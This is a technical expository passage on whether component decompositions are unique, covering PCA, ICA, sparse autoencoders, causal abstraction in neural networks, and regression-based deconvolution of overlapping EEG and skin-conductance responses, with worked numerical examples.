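The result can also depend heavily on which data the analyst has. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) applied PCA to different collections of text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched between any two collections, and the median was 1%. For SAEs, the share that matched was between 26% and 59%.

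Independent component analysis (ICA) allows the directions to lie at any angle but assumes that the strengths are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this assumption determines the components, apart from order and scale, if A is invertible and at most one component has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The limit on Gaussian components is needed because two independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are also independent, so independence cannot identify the original ones.

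With other distributions, rotation usually destroys independence. Suppose two sensors give the readings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often. One decomposition has a separate component for each sensor. Each component is +1 or −1, and neither helps predict the other. Another decomposition uses the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each reading then has exactly one nonzero component, so if one is zero, we know the other is not. The diagonal components are uncorrelated but not independent, so ICA returns the first decomposition.

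Assuming that components are independent gives the wrong decomposition if two processes actually take turns, and the error can't be detected from the fit, which is still perfect. The assumption is risky when components respond to the same events, as orienting and anticipation do during conditioning. Standard independent component analysis (ICA) also finds no more components than there are sensors, so it is unsuitable for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions.

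Dictionary learning, the general approach behind SAEs, allows more components than sensors. It assumes sparsity, meaning that at most k of the m components are active at once. With k = 1, it selects the diagonal components for the four readings above, because only they leave one component active at a time. If both processes actually act on every occasion, dictionary learning gives the wrong division. PCA cannot distinguish the two divisions, since the readings vary equally in every direction. ICA and dictionary learning therefore divide the same four readings differently, and each division fits perfectly and is unique under its method's assumption.

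### A uniqueness theorem for sparse components

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparse components are unique, apart from order and scale, under these conditions:

- Each data point y equals Aa exactly, with no noise, where a is the list of the m component strengths.
- No more than k strengths in each list differ from zero, and any rival decomposition has the same m and k.
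- No two different lists with at most k active components give the same y. This is the spark condition, and it holds when every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, so that no column in the set is a combination of the others.
- The data include enough suitably varied examples of every combination of k components.

The rival dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself, so the theorem rules out a wide range of alternatives.

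The last condition is demanding. If k of m components are active at once, there are C(m, k) possible combinations, or 45 when two of ten are active. The main theorem uses k × C(m, k)² data points, which is 4,050 in this example. If the strengths are random, (k + 1) × C(m, k) = 135 points are enough with probability one. But for an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 40 are active at once, even the smaller formula gives about 10⁹⁸ data points. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer points can be enough in practice. When Nelson and colleagues simulated data with 4,096 true components, their best method gave almost identical dictionaries in separate runs after about 82 million samples.

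### Do sparse autoencoders meet the conditions?

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that an SAE's features are unique if it keeps exactly k latents active and reconstructs its input with no error, because it then satisfies the spark condition. SAEs trained on language models have reconstruction errors, often large ones, so the result does not guarantee that their features are unique.

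Checking the spark condition directly is impractical for a large dictionary, so researchers use simpler tests, such as measuring the largest overlap (absolute cosine) between any two directions. One standard guarantee of uniqueness requires this overlap to be less than 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.013 for k = 40. But the Welch bound implies that some pair among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions must overlap by at least about 0.033. No dictionary of this size can therefore pass the test for k = 40, although its strengths might still be unique.

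*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can fail to recover the strengths of features even when it has learned the right directions. In one example, a network with only two dimensions represents three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first feature has a dimension to itself. The other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension, so the activation there is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third appears absent. Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears as features become extremely sparse, because two features are then almost never active together. The proof assumes that features occur independently and never point in partly the same direction, and it uses a simplified SAE.

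Hierarchies cause a different problem, because a specific feature such as "jazz" may never occur without a general one such as "music". In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that when the SAE training formula penalises the sum of the strengths, no latent in an optimal solution is active only when some other latent is active. An optimal SAE therefore can't keep a general latent alongside a specific one that depends on it, even if the network represents the hierarchy that way, so feature splitting isn't evidence that the network lacks the general category. Dorrell also finds that as the dictionary grows without limit, the formula favours a separate latent for every direction in which a data point lies.

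Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" features, whose directions are distinct enough for their strengths to be recovered. They also assume that all combinations of K features occur with varied strengths. Under these conditions, any exact dictionary with fewer features than the atomic one must sometimes use at least twice as many of them to describe an input, and no exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K active features. Further theorems allow for some error and predict that larger SAEs will keep the most common features found by smaller ones.

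Hierarchies break the assumption about combinations, and Peng and colleagues show what remains of uniqueness. Let "music" have the direction (1, 0) and "jazz" the direction (0, 1), and let a text about jazz have strengths of 2 and 1. The activation is

2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = (2, 1)

We can also write it as

3(1, 0) + 1(−1, 1) = (2, 1)

The same change works for every text, provided that "jazz" never occurs without "music". The same texts activate each feature in both versions, but the direction for "jazz" differs. Ablating the "jazz" component therefore leaves (2, 0) in the first version and (3, 0) in the second.

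The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Dorrell's formula penalises the features' total strength, which favours merging "music" and "jazz", as in the "red triangle" example. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features, so a parent feature and its child can both remain if the limit is high enough.

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. This is evidence against the view that features simply fragment as dictionaries grow. But a match required a cosine of only 0.7, so matched directions could be about 45 degrees apart. Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, describe dictionaries with an average cosine of about 0.6 as essentially unidentified. Peng and colleagues acknowledge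 that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atomic features exist.

Even a stable dictionary may not be enough to fix a single decomposition, because Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two SAEs to reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input. They also prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same directions and strengths if their errors are small, their latents co-occur in varied combinations, and the directions active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular.

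In their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, ordinary SAEs fell well short of this ideal. After they matched the latents of separately trained standard SAEs, the average cosine between directions was 0.81, but on a typical input only 40% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. Allowing negative strengths raised this overlap to 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse. The version with the best reconstruction had the lowest overlap, 38%, so a researcher choosing among these SAEs by goodness of fit would have picked the one whose active latents were least reproducible.

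### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers who start with an algorithm and search a network for it can use causal abstraction. They name the algorithm's intermediate variables and test whether interventions on the network have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm. For the task of choosing between two names, one variable might record whether the sentence has the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Copying this variable's value from a sentence with one order to a sentence with the other should reverse the algorithm's answer.

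Researchers need an alignment map to perform the same exchange in the network. This is an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates. They assign some of the coordinates to the variable, replace only those coordinates' values in one run with their values from a run on another input, and convert the result back into activations. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm.

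The alignment map has a similar role to R in the rotation problem, but it need not be a matrix. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
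- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result covers interventions that use values real inputs can produce. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can work like a lookup table. For each exchange, it can supply an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The match then reflects what the map contains more than how the network works. Sutter and colleagues consider the second and third assumptions their strongest. They prove that transformers almost surely satisfy the second before training if the numbers have unlimited precision. They accept that the third can fail in some networks.

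The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether they could find one. In the first task, a small network was given two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the members matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the network matched two of the candidate algorithms less well in its third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where it held the algorithms' variables. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. The match with a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were too simple.

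On the name task, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned about particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

The obvious reply is to restrict the map, and most researchers already use linear ones. Sutter and colleagues agree that this makes sense if there is reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do. In the experiments on names, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the network's ability. Sutter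 and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify drawing a conclusion from it, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network.

A restriction on the allowed maps can be both too strict and too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations fail to recover meaningful variables in some tasks, while more flexible linear maps can create false ones. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, testing for influences that the map ignores, and changing several variables together. These steps reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match may not determine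 where each variable is located in the network unless the researcher also specifies which part corresponds to which variable.

The test with new names is probably the most useful check, because a map that only memorises its training cases should fail it. Passing would not show that the algorithm is unique, since two different algorithms might both pass. The enumeration by Méloux and colleagues shows that such alternatives can exist even in a very small network.

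### Useful and unique decompositions

A decomposition can be useful without being unique. The two-exponential curve predicts Lanczos's values well anywhere between x = 0 and x = 1.15, so it could be used to fill in a missing measurement there. It is less accurate outside this range. At x = 3, it gives 0.0027 instead of the correct 0.0048.

SAEs can likewise be useful without being unique. Nelson and colleagues compared their more stable versions with the standard SAE on practical tests. All were about equally good at identifying known concepts, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. The standard SAE was the best at removing misleading correlations from a classifier, although this test involved setting latents to zero, which may suit its design better. A researcher who only wants a reliable classifier can judge an SAE by these results, whether or not another training run would find the same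 latents.

Uniqueness matters when the claim is about the components themselves. Both divisions in the two-sensor example reproduce the recordings, so either would do for storing or summarising them. But they differ on whether component 1 changed between the occasions, and on what removing it would do. On the first occasion, when the sensors read 3 and 5, removing it would leave readings of 1 and 3 under the first division, and 0 and 2 under the second. The recordings alone support neither prediction.

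## Separating overlapping responses by their timing

The rotation problem arises when an analyst knows neither how each component affects the sensors nor how strong it is on each occasion. Researchers who record brain and skin responses often know exactly when the events that triggered them occurred. Deconvolution uses these times to recover the individual responses from their sum. It works even if the responses aren't independent or sparse, but the events have to vary, usually in their spacing.

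### Event-related potentials

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. A single picture or sound changes these voltages only slightly, and other activity usually hides the change. Researchers therefore present many similar events, take the stretch of recording around each one and average the stretches point by point. Activity unrelated to the events tends to cancel out, and the resulting average is called the event-related potential (ERP).

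Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025), in *Brain responses vary in duration*, point out that averaging assumes the same response on every trial. In the oddball task, one of their examples, people press one button for a common stimulus and another for a rare one. Starting about 350 milliseconds (ms) after the stimulus appears, the voltage differs between rare and common stimuli, in a wave known as the P300 or P3. People press the button for a common stimulus after about 430 ms on average, but the brain's response to a stimulus typically lasts more than 600 ms, so the electrodes pick up activity related to the stimulus and the press at the same time.

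A peak in an ERP marks the point where the sum of the overlapping responses is highest, and it need not be a component. Suppose one response has the values 4, 3 and 0 at three successive time points, and another has the values 0, 3 and 4. Their sum is 4, 6 and 4, which peaks at the middle point, where neither response has a peak.

The height of the peak in an average can mislead too. Suppose a response of 2, 6 and 2 starts at the first time point on one trial, the second on the next and the third on the last. The average of the three trials peaks at 3.3, although the response reached 6 every time. *Compensation of Trial-to-Trial Latency Jitter Reveals the Parietal Retrieval Success Effect* (Murray, Ouyang and Donaldson, 2019) gives a clinical example. People with schizophrenia tend to have a smaller average P3, but their reaction times also vary more, so the average may be smaller only because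 the timing of their P3 is less regular.

Overlap can also create differences between conditions. In *Unfold*, Ehinger and Dimigen (2019) simulated an experiment in which people press a button to sort pictures of faces and houses, and respond faster to faces. Activity related to the press therefore appears earlier in the average for faces than in the average for houses. The two averages differ at several points for this reason alone, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in how the brain processes the pictures.

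### Deconvolution by regression

*Regression-based estimation of ERP waveforms* (Smith and Kutas, 2015) shows how to separate overlapping responses with ordinary regression. The analyst works with the continuous recording instead of cutting it into trials, and first chooses which types of event to include and how long the response to each could last.

Each combination of an event type and a time lag then gets its own predictor. The predictor for "100 ms after a picture", for example, is 1 at every moment that falls 100 ms after a picture and 0 at all other moments. These predictors form the columns of a matrix X, which has a row for each moment of the recording. (In the rotation problem, X held the recordings themselves.) The model is

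y = Xb + noise

where y is the recorded voltage and b is the list of unknown responses, with one value for each event type and lag. If a picture appeared 500 ms ago and another 100 ms ago, the model predicts a voltage equal to the picture response at 500 ms plus the picture response at 100 ms.

Least-squares estimation chooses the b that makes the sum of the squared differences between y and Xb as small as possible. If no column of X is a combination of the others, there is exactly one such b:

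b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The calculation can be large. EEG equipment typically takes 200 to 1,000 readings a second, so each second of a response adds 200 to 1,000 unknown values per predictor. But X consists mostly of zeros, and modern software can exploit this.

### Why the gaps must vary

Suppose event A produces the response (3, 1) and event B produces (2, 2), and B always follows A by one time step. The second part of A's response coincides with the first part of B's, so the record is (3, 1 + 2, 2) = (3, 3, 2). The analyst knows the record and the times of the events and wants to find the two values in each response, A₁ and A₂ for A and B₁ and B₂ for B.

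| Time step | B one step after A | B two steps after A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ = 3 | A₁ = 3 |
| 2 | A₂ + B₁ = 3 | A₂ = 1 |
| 3 | B₂ = 2 | B₁ = 2 |
| 4 | – | B₂ = 2 |

With the one-step gap, the data determine only the sum of A₂ and B₁. The responses A = (3, 0) and B = (3, 2) fit the record exactly as well as the true ones, and so do infinitely many others. The columns of X for A₂ and B₁ are identical because the two lags always occur at the same moment. Repeating the trial would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate A₂ from B₁.

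One trial with a two-step gap rules out the alternative, which predicts the record (3, 0, 3, 2). The true responses give (3, 1, 2, 2).

Real recordings are noisy, so a single trial with the two-step gap is rarely enough to estimate A₂ precisely. Suppose the experiment has 100 trials and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of A₁ is then 0.10 whatever the gaps are. If only one trial has the two-step gap, the standard error of A₂ is 0.71, about seven times as large. If half the trials have it, the standard error of A₂ falls to 0.12.

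The experiment must supply this variation, because no later calculation can. An analyst can still get a unique answer from the one-step trials by adding a penalty on large values, as some regression software allows. But a light penalty would give A₂ and B₁ incorrect values close to 1.5 each, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. Ehinger and Dimigen show a related problem in a noisy simulation with two strongly correlated predictors, where the penalty made the estimates much steadier but also shrank the effects towards zero.

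Variation in the stimuli can partly make up for constant gaps between them. Suppose words come every 300 ms, and more unexpected words produce larger responses. The analyst can't recover the part of the response that is the same for every word, because it always overlaps with itself in the same way. But unexpectedness differs from word to word, so the analyst can work out how the response changes with it.

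Smith and Kutas tested this reasoning on simulated recordings in which 2,000 events occurred in about ten minutes and the true response to each was known. When the gaps between events varied from 200 to 400 ms, an average of 3.8 responses overlapped at any moment. Averaging gave an entirely wrong result, while the regression recovered the true response. When the gap was always 300 ms and a stimulus property was highly correlated from one event to the next (r = .9), the regression still recovered the effect of the property, but its estimates of the part of the response that was the same for every event were very noisy. The regression worked best when both the gaps and the stimuli varied.

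The analyst must also include every event that matters and allow enough time for each response, because the model treats responses to omitted events, or outside the allowed time, as zero. If a response lasts 900 ms but the model allows only 600 ms, the last 300 ms can be wrongly attributed to another event. Deleting an event because an eye blink spoiled the recording can cause the same problem. Analysts therefore usually leave out the spoiled readings but keep the event in the model, so that its effect on the remaining readings is still accounted for.

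### Stimulus, movement and button press

Smith and Kutas applied the method to 673 trials from seven students who pressed a button quickly for some stimuli and withheld the press for others. They first divided the trials with a press into four groups by reaction time and averaged each group. The averages for the three faster groups had positive peaks at slightly different times around 350 ms, while the average for the slowest group had no clear peak. The averages still differed after 800 ms. Someone reading them might conclude that the brain's response to the stimulus comes later and changes shape when people are slow.

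They then fitted a model with one response that started at the stimulus and another centred on the press. The fitted response to the press was large and positive, and it began shortly before the press. When they subtracted this response from the trials, the shift in the peak and the long-lasting differences disappeared. The subtraction also revealed a difference between trials with and without a press from 400 to 700 ms. These trials had looked alike in that period because the response to the press happened to resemble a response to the stimulus on trials without a press.

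Two responses therefore explain most of the pattern, but this does not rule out a single response. The model assumed that the response to the stimulus was the same at every reaction time. When Smith and Kutas let it vary freely with reaction time, they could no longer separate the two responses well enough for the estimates to be useful. They concede that a very complicated response to the stimulus alone could produce the whole pattern, and that no analysis of the data could exclude it. The case for two responses depends partly on the fact that they are the simpler explanation.

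Ehinger and Dimigen wrote Unfold, a free toolbox that performs this kind of regression and can also fit curved relationships, such as the effect of a picture's brightness. They demonstrated it on one participant, who judged the emotion in 120 photographs of faces. Eye tracking showed that the participant made tiny involuntary eye movements on most trials, usually towards the mouth. Each movement shifts the image on the retina and causes its own brain response. Ehinger and Dimigen modelled the responses to the photograph, the eye movements and the button press separately, and attributed a substantial part of the apparent P300 to the movements and the press. The average reaction time was 836 ms, so even a fairly late press can distort the response to a stimulus. One person's data can't show how large the distortion usually is.

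Correcting for overlap can change a study's conclusions. *Neural correlates of error-monitoring and mindset* used an older method called Adjar to correct the brain responses that followed correct and incorrect answers. Before the correction, the difference between the two responses in a late time window was significantly related to participants' mindset. Afterwards, the relation was no longer significant (p = .117). Overlap may have caused the original result, but the loss of significance does not establish that, because the size of the relation may have changed little.

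Researchers now also use deconvolution outside tightly controlled tasks. In *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction*, Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher (2026) recorded people following a partner's spoken instructions to move objects on a shelf. They estimated separate responses to the spoken nouns and to each pause of the eyes on an object. Natural behaviour gives plenty of variation in timing, but the experimenter does not control it. A listener may look at an object sooner when the instruction is easy to understand, so the time between hearing the word and looking at the object may be related to how the brain responds to the word.

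### When a response depends on the gap

The regression assumes that overlapping responses add and that a response doesn't depend on the gap between events. Ehinger and Dimigen consider adding the electrical fields well justified. They are less confident about the second assumption, because one event can change how the brain processes the next. For example, the second of two identical sounds may produce a weaker response if it follows quickly.

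Suppose B's response is (2, 2) after a two-step gap but only (1, 1) after a one-step gap, while A's response is always (3, 1). The records are (3, 2, 1) for the short gap and (3, 1, 2, 2) for the long one. With one trial of each, least squares estimates A as (3, 0.67) and B as (1.67, 1.5). The second value for A is too low, although A's response never changed. This is called misallocation of variance: the model attributes part of a change in B to A.

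The failure is detectable here because the fitted responses no longer reproduce the records exactly. For instance, they predict 2.33 at the second step of the short-gap trial, where the record has 2. If every gap had been short, the fit would have been perfect and the analyst would have had no warning. Variation in timing therefore helps both to separate the responses and to check the assumptions behind the separation.

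Smith and Kutas say the brain surely violates the assumptions to some extent, and recommend finding out how. A researcher can run the same experiment with short and long gaps between events and compare the estimated responses. If they differ, the gap has an effect beyond overlap. A weaker check is whether the overlap model predicts new data better than simple averages do. They cite a 2013 study by Burns and colleagues, who showed people 12 images a second and found that the model predicted better with the same number of unknown values. This shows that the model improves on averaging, which ignores overlap, but not that the assumptions hold.

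Separating overlapping responses is harder when the task ties the gap between events to the response. When someone looks around a scene, each pause of the eyes ends roughly when the next begins, so a longer pause also means a longer gap. Skukies and colleagues simulated recordings in which the length of each event changed the shape of its response and also set the time of the next event. The model that performed best corrected for overlap and let the response change smoothly with the event's length. Modelling the length alone, which some researchers had proposed as a way to correct for overlap, was less accurate in these simulations than a plain average.

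The first simulations by Skukies and colleagues also produced false responses, with smooth waves appearing in the estimates even when the recording was pure noise. The waves disappeared when they added just 20 breaks to the 500 events, one after every 25. They think the waves arose because, without breaks, an event's length and the timing of the next event carried the same information. An event next to a break has a length but no neighbour on one side, which let the analysis separate the two.

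The same approach changed the results in real data from people looking at natural scenes. Without overlap correction, the length of a pause seemed to affect the brain's response over the front, centre and back of the head. Correcting for overlap shrank or removed most of these effects, but one over the centre remained at about 450 ms, so overlap did not explain them all.

### Residue iteration decomposition

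Regression needs a recorded time for each event, but some processes, such as making a decision, have no recorded time. Ouyang and colleagues developed residue iteration decomposition (RIDE), which estimates the missing times from the EEG. Murray and colleagues explain that RIDE divides the recording into a part S that follows the stimulus at a fixed delay, a part R that moves with the person's response, and a central part C whose timing varies from trial to trial and matches neither the stimulus nor the response.

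The program starts with a rough guess at when C occurs on each trial. To estimate S, it subtracts the current estimates of C and R from every trial, lines up the remainders by the stimulus and takes the median at each time point. It estimates C and R in the same way, lining up the remainders by the guessed time of C or by the button press, and repeats the cycle until the estimates settle. It then subtracts S and R from each trial and slides the estimated C along the remainder. The position with the best match becomes the new time of C on that trial. The program re-estimates all three parts using the new times, and repeats the whole process until the times also settle.

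Before the loop starts, the researcher sets a time window for each part, and the program looks for the part only there. The choice of windows therefore affects the division. If activity at 250 ms lies inside the window for S but outside the one for C, the program can't assign it to C, whatever caused it. The timing of C must also vary between trials. If C occurred at almost the same time on every trial, it would be as hard to separate from S as A is from B when the gap between them is constant.

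RIDE doesn't test how many parts there are, so three parts in its output are not evidence of three processes. Murray and colleagues state that every waveform will include both S and C, and the researcher decides whether to include R. The search for C can also create a peak from noise. Suppose three trials contain only the random values (2, 0, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 2). Their ordinary average is zero at every point, but if the program lines up the trials by their highest values, the average has a peak of 2.

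This risk affects how we should read *Functional Dissociation of Latency-Variable, Stimulus- and Response-Locked Target P3 Sub-components* (Brydges and Barceló, 2018). The 22 participants sorted striped patterns by colour or by stripe thickness, and an occasional grey pattern told them to keep the current rule or switch to the other. Brydges and Barceló found activity resembling a P3 in all three parts and concluded that several distinct processes contribute to the P3. Finding such activity in each part is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a single process could also be spread across the parts if its timing followed the stimulus on some trials and the press on others.

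They predicted that switching rules would mainly affect C, and that the P3-like activity of S and R would not differ between conditions. Nothing in the procedure forces a change of rule to affect the parts differently, so a clear difference of this kind would support the division more strongly than the three waveforms do.

Murray and colleagues used RIDE to correct for irregular timing in the brain responses of older adults. Participants learned the positions of words around a circle and later tried to recall those positions. In ordinary averages, the brain response linked to successful recall was very weak. After the correction, it was clearer, larger for accurate answers than for inaccurate ones, and absent for guesses. Lining up noise could raise the peaks in every condition, but it would not easily produce this ordering unless some conditions were noisier than others.

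### Model-based skin conductance analysis

Skin conductance responses overlap for much longer than brain responses because each takes many seconds to fade. Bach, Flandin and colleagues (2009), in *Time-series analysis for rapid event-related skin conductance responses*, adapted a regression method from brain imaging to separate overlapping skin conductance responses. They assumed that a person's response to a given kind of event always has the same shape and varies only in size, that overlapping responses add together, and that the signal returns to zero after each response once a filter has removed slow drift.

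Bach and colleagues considered two ways of choosing the shape of the response. The analyst can estimate every time point, as Smith and Kutas do for the EEG. For a 30-second response with ten readings a second, that means estimating 300 values. Or the analyst can fix a standard shape in advance and estimate only its size. They preferred the standard shape because estimating every point is more likely to overfit, which means including random fluctuations in the recording as part of the response.

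To find a standard shape, they played loud noises and showed unpleasant pictures to 22 people, at least 29 seconds apart so that the responses could be seen separately. The single shape that best summarised all 440 responses accounted for 53% of their variation. Allowing each person a different shape raised this to 67.5%, and allowing a different shape for each person and each type of event raised it to 72.7%. People therefore differ enough for a common shape to misrepresent some of them. Using one shape for noises and another for pictures, but the same two for everyone, reduced the unexplained variation by only 1.6%. Some of the unexplained variation was spontaneous sweating and measurement noise, which no response shape should explain.

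A model that fixes the shape of a response must also specify when the response starts. Bach and Melinscak (2020), in *Psychophysiological modelling and the measurement of fear conditioning*, describe two models that do this differently. One assumes that each response starts at a constant delay after its event. The other estimates the timing, duration and strength of the nerve signal to the sweat glands after the cue, and uses the strength as the measure of fear memory.

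The more flexible model suits cues that people respond to at varying times. But Bach and Melinscak, whose laboratory developed both models, warn that it may overfit when the shock follows the cue by less than two seconds. The delay cannot vary much in so short an interval, so the flexibility may not be needed. The responses to the cue and the shock also overlap almost completely, and a slightly later cue response can have much the same effect on the total as a slightly larger shock response, so the extra flexibility makes it easier to fit noise.

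Bach and Melinscak compare scoring methods by how well they recover a difference the experimenter intended to create. After simple conditioning, for example, a good score should clearly separate the cue that predicted a shock from the one that did not. In two experiments with 3.5 seconds between cue and shock, the flexible model separated the cues better than conventional peak scoring did. This is a sensible way to choose a measure of learning, but it doesn't test whether the model has divided the signal correctly. In Luck and Lipp's data, the single score did well by the same standard but missed the effect of their instruction.

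The flexible model can't yet resolve the dispute over early and late conditioned responses. Its developers evaluated it for intervals of up to four seconds and advise against using it for much longer ones, but the experiments in that dispute used cues of six or eight seconds. Those experiments also kept the cue length constant. As with A and B at a constant gap, we therefore can't tell from the timing of a late response whether the response depends on the cue or on the expected shock.

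## Tests on systems whose components are known

The true components of a real brain or skin response are unknown, so researchers who divide one can't check the result directly. Instead, they test the method on artificial data. They build a signal or a network from components they choose, run the method without giving it those components, and count how many it recovers. Smith and Kutas tested overlap correction this way. Psychophysiologists have used the same design since the 1980s to test methods that do not rely on the timing of events.

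A method that passes such a test can work on data with the properties the researchers built in, but it may still fail on real data that lack them. Failures are often more informative, because if a method fails on data that meet its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on data that may not. But a method may also fail because the artificial data contain too little information for any method to succeed. Researchers can rule this out by showing that another method succeeds on the same data.

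### Misallocation of variance

*Addressing Misallocation of Variance in Principal Components Analysis of Event-Related Potentials* (Dien, 1998) describes principal components analysis (PCA) as the most common way to separate the overlapping parts of a brain response. The analyst usually starts with many averaged waveforms, one for each combination of participant, condition and electrode, and uses PCA to find time points whose voltages rise and fall together across the waveforms. Each resulting factor has a time course and a score for every waveform. The analyst keeps the largest few factors and rotates them, which changes their shapes but not how well they jointly fit the data. The usual rotation, Varimax, favours factors that are large at a few time points and near zero elsewhere, and keeps the factors uncorrelated.

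The analyst needs such a preference because of the rotation problem. In Dien's example, one condition produces an early wave called the P2, another produces the later P3, and a third produces both. The P2 and the P3 account for all three waveforms, but so do the factors "P2 plus P3" and "P2 minus P3". Varimax would tend to choose the separate waves, which is right if each brain response is a single bump at its own time.

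Wood and McCarthy tested the standard principal component analysis (PCA) procedure in 1984 on simulated components whose sizes they controlled. When they changed one component, the analysis misallocated variance by attributing part of the effect to an overlapping component. According to Dien, they still recommended PCA because measuring peak height also mixes overlapping components and makes the problem easier to overlook.

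Möcks and Verleger (1986), in *Principal component analysis of event-related potentials*, traced the error to the rotation. They reproduced it using Varimax alone, without PCA, and showed that the original components could be reconstructed perfectly from the unrotated factors, so PCA had not lost any information. But this reconstruction requires already knowing the original components. They stressed that infinitely many sets of original components lead to the same final solution, and that no method can overcome this.

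Achim and Marcantoni (1997) showed in *Principal component analysis of event-related potentials: misallocation of variance revisited* that the error depends only on whether the analyst has correctly identified the component that the experiment changed. Suppose component A has the values (2, 4, 2, 0) at four time points and component B has (0, 2, 4, 2). In the first condition, both have a strength of 1, so the recording is their sum, (2, 6, 6, 2). In the second, the strength of A rises to 2, and the recording is (4, 10, 8, 2). An analyst can get either shape wrong and still fit both recordings perfectly.

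| Shapes the analyst uses | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| B wrong: (1, 4, 5, 2) | 0.5 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| A wrong: (2, 5, 4, 1) | 1 → 2 | 0.5 → 0 |

If only B's shape is wrong, the analyst still finds that A rose by 1 and B stayed the same. But if only A's shape is wrong, the analyst finds a fall in B, although B did not change. Achim and Marcantoni simulated seven imperfect rotations, and their account correctly predicted the presence, direction and size of the false effects. An analyst who doesn't know which component the experiment changed can't know which shape has to be right.

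They also tested the topographic component model, which Möcks had proposed. It assumes that each component has one time course and one pattern across the scalp, and that only its strength differs between people. The recording from person i is then

Xᵢ = ADᵢB

where A holds the time courses, B holds the scalp patterns and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that person's strengths. A rotation R would change Dᵢ into R⁻¹DᵢR, which must also be diagonal for every person. Suppose two people have the strengths (1, 1) and (1, 2). If R = [1 −1; 0 1], the first person's matrix stays diagonal but the second person's becomes [1 1; 0 2], so the model excludes this rotation. If the strengths vary in different proportions from person to person, only reordering or rescaling the components is possible.

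Achim and Marcantoni simulated two groups of participants that differed in one component. Across 100 simulations, both PCA and the topographic model always detected this difference. PCA also found differences in other components, whereas the topographic model did so only when the random strengths of those components happened to differ between the groups. The topographic model clearly succeeded in this test, but the simulated time courses and scalp patterns were the same for everyone, as the model assumes. Dien points out that this assumption is the model's weakness, since the timing of real responses such as the P3 varies.

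### Overlap, correlation and the number of factors

Chapman and McCrary reanalysed the 1984 simulation in 1995 and disputed the role of overlap. They found that the sizes of the two components had been accidentally correlated. When they removed the correlation, the misallocation disappeared, although the components still overlapped in time.

Dien tested the two explanations separately. He built a short component and a longer one from half sine waves, each with 65 time points and 65 electrodes, and varied whether they overlapped in time and whether their sizes were correlated across electrodes (r = −.3). He made 100 data sets for each combination, with almost no noise. The table gives the median correlation between the true and recovered time courses of the short component. Promax rotation starts from the Varimax solution and then allows the factors to be correlated.

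| Overlap in time | Sizes correlated | Varimax | Promax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | .9994 | not reported |
| No | Yes | .9673 | .9999 |
| Yes | No | .9912 | .9882 |
| Yes | Yes | .9949 | .9976 |

Both explanations were right, since either overlap or correlation alone was enough to distort the result. Promax almost eliminated the distortion from correlation, but with overlap alone it made the time course slightly worse while improving the scalp pattern. The numbers make the results look better than they were, because Dien saw a notable distortion even at .9949, and the worst data set in that group had a correlation of only .7370. The two simulated conditions were identical, so this test measured the shapes of the components and not the effects of an experiment.

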